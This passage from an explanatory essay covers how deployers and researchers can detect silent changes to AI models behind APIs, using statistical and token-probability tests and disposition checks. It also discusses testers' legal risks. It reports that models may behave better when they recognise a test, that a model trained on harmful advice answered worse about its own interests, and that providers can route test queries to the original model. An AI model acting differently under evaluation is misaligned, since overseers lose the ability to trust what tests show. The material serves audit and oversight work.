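The claims have to be independent, so running 186 of them ten times each doesn't count as testing 1,860 claims. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes results look more precise than they are. If repeated scores for the same claim had a correlation of 0.9, the 1,860 runs would give the office about as much information as 204 separate claims run once each.

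The office can do better by running the same claims through both versions, because differences between claimants then cancel out. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models. Medical researchers do the same when they give two screening tests to the same patients, and *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses a formula that also works here:

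n = (1.960√d + 0.842√(d − 0.02²))² / 0.02²

Here d is the share of claims whose outcome differs between the two runs, and 0.02 is the rise the office wants to detect. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for d, which here are 2%, if every change is a new flag, and about 9.5%, if the two versions' decisions are unrelated.

| How the second run differs from the first | d | Claims needed |
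|---|---|---|
| Every change is a new flag | 2% | 390 |
| The vendor's update: 250 new flags and 50 dropped per 10,000 | 3% | 590 |
| The same update, with random disagreement adding one point | 4% | 780 |
| The two versions' decisions are unrelated | 9.5% | 1,870 |

For this update, the office needs about 590 claims in total instead of 3,720. The third row shows that an erratic system needs a larger test, which is another reason to measure randomness first. This test only detects changes in the flagged share, so it would miss the model replacement. To detect that, the office has to compare D with how often the system normally gives different results for the same claim.

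Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on new cases as well as the fixed set, because old claims become less useful as people's circumstances change.

### Comparing whole answers

A flag is a yes-or-no outcome, but many systems produce text, and two versions can word the same answer differently without changing its meaning. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers. Their test needs only the text, plus a reference to compare it with, which can be the same service at an earlier date or a copy of the model that the tester runs:

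1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from the reference and ten from the service under test.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, measure the share of positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Calculate M = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets). If answers match at 30% of positions within each set but only 25% between them, M is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10.
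4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets and calculate M again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an M as large as the real one, conclude that the services differ.

The shuffling keeps the test's false alarm rate at about 5%. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. It was much less likely to detect a change when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

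Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, in summer 2024. All served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

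The same test did much worse on smaller quantized models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider can also make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since the tested models' answers about their size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time.

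### Tracking token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. After many repeats, they average the figure for each token and calculate:

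S = average over all tokens of |average before − average after|

If a token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.35, it contributes 0.15. The tester then shuffles the results, as in the previous method, to see whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Nearly any change to a model shifts its token probabilities a little, so tracking them can detect a single step of further training. The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models and scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Token probabilities scored 0.915. Model equality testing scored 0.670, probably because many of the alterations were much smaller than those Gao and colleagues had tried. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with token probabilities and $146 with model equality testing.

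They also checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They used a strict standard for flagging changes, but nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many others they missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

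The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers or a filter that checks them afterwards.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect a change to a model from its output alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model switches between them seemingly at random. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives only one of the two.

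The tester finds such prompts by trying many short ones three times each, then samples the ones found 50 times each as a reference. If two tokens are equally likely and the tester later samples an unchanged model ten times, the chance of getting the same token every time is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. With three samples, it is 25%. The researchers used three samples to save money, and compensated by combining five prompts and, in their field test, counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

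Researchers found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

The researchers tested only cheap endpoints and found suitable prompts for about three-quarters of them. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the model's first token. The method works best when the tester can lower the model's randomness, so it may be hard to use on GPT-6 Astra and other models without that setting.

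### Measuring changed dispositions

These methods are so sensitive that they can flag changes that make no difference to users. Kaplan's test, published in October 2026, checks for changes in a model's dispositions, stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight.

For each of two dispositions, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model write six versions of each. A third set used 35 standard harmful requests. The model under test answered each prompt twice, and a separate model labeled each answer as acceptable or not. Kaplan compared the share of acceptable answers before and after a change. Because six wordings of one question aren't independent, Kaplan based the error margins on the 30 questions.

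As a check, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Two of 40 such comparisons on one disposition gave a false alarm, as expected at the 5% level. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 to 11 percentage points for the two main dispositions, and up to 23 for the harmful requests. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions. When Kaplan finds no change, the result includes how large a change the test could have missed. The benefits office should do the same, because a test of only 50 claims could miss a real rise.

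Kaplan also trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. The first model's share of acceptable answers about its own interests was 30 points lower with step-by-step reasoning off, but only 1.2 points lower with it on, which is well within the noise. A deployer should therefore test a model with the reasoning setting it uses in practice, and test again if that setting changes.

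The study covered two small open models and changes that Kaplan made deliberately, so it doesn't show how well the test would detect a provider's update. The questions also looked like test questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

### Testing an update before adopting it

A deployer that can choose when to install an update can test it before it affects people. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes that deployers write down what the system must do, sort their tests by type of risk, and run each test several times. If the update failed in any category, they would hold it back while they adjusted the prompt, switched to a fallback or reviewed the results.

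The benefits office could require the system to flag between 3% and 5% of last month's claims, give a reason for every flag, and never flag someone for a missing payslip if they have sent a letter from their employer. The vendor's update might meet the last two requirements, but it would fail the first because it flags 6% of the claims. The office would then have to decide whether that was acceptable before anyone waited for their money.

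Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming prompts three to five times. Results were fairly stable for tasks involving logins and databases, but often differed from one model to another for tasks that required a strict data format. A single overall score could have hidden this difference. In one case, code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change, but with so few runs the failure could easily have been chance. They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

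This approach works only if the deployer can refuse the update. If the office uses an alias, or the provider changes a filter behind a fixed model name, the new behaviour takes effect before the office can test it, so the office also needs regular monitoring.

### What a detected change leaves open

If the same claims now produce 50% more flags, the office still doesn't know why. The vendor may have retrained the model, edited the prompt, lowered the cut-off or moved the system to different computers. The saved pages can help narrow this down. If the changelog has an entry for that week, the office has a likely explanation. If neither the log nor the published rules changed, it has good reason to question the vendor, and its contract should require an answer. The office can't tell from the test results alone whether the change is a new standard or a bug, and it needs to know which to decide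 what to tell claimants.

A detected difference may be harmless. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two services' answers differed and how much their programming accuracy differed.

Affected people are much less able to detect changes than the office is. Ana saw only one decision, on her own claim. An advice charity that saw 60 claims a month would need 31 months under each version to reach 1,860 claims. A journalist can't file hundreds of invented claims, because that would be fraud. Outsiders need the office to publish its monthly figures or let researchers use a test copy of the system. A rise from 400 flags to 600 would stand out in the monthly figures, even if its cause was unclear.

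### Whether testers need legal protection

A journalist or researcher who tests a commercial model also has to consider its terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers they studied could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, in language broad enough that it might cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause of this kind, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

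*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, argues that terms of service meant to deter malicious users also forbid safety research, and that companies can enforce them by suspending accounts. Companies often say they welcome independent research but don't make clear what they allow. Existing legal protections cover security research but not other good-faith research, such as tests for bias. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers acting in good faith from suspension or a lawsuit if they met certain conditions. Without one, a researcher who depends on an account for other work may decide that a test isn't worth the risk.

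Providers have some good reasons for restrictions. A competitor could collect millions of answers to train its own model, and someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards can claim to be a researcher. Detailed output also carries risks, since researchers have used log probabilities to recover hidden prompts and part of a proprietary model. Cai and colleagues report that after such work, several major providers removed or restricted a feature that had let users reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities.

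These reasons justify limiting how many requests people send and what they do with the answers, but not stopping someone from sending the letter "x" once an hour or publishing a comparison of 590 test cases. A safe harbour could cap requests and exclude people who train competing models.

Any duty to notify the provider of a test should apply only after the test, because a provider that knows who is testing can send that person's requests to the original model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which the provider recognises well-known test questions and sends those to the original model.

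A safe harbour wouldn't require providers to return log probabilities or keep old versions available, so some changes would remain hard to detect. The benefits office doesn't have to wait for a new law, though. As the vendor's customer, it can insist on a contract that lets it test the system whenever it likes and publish the results.
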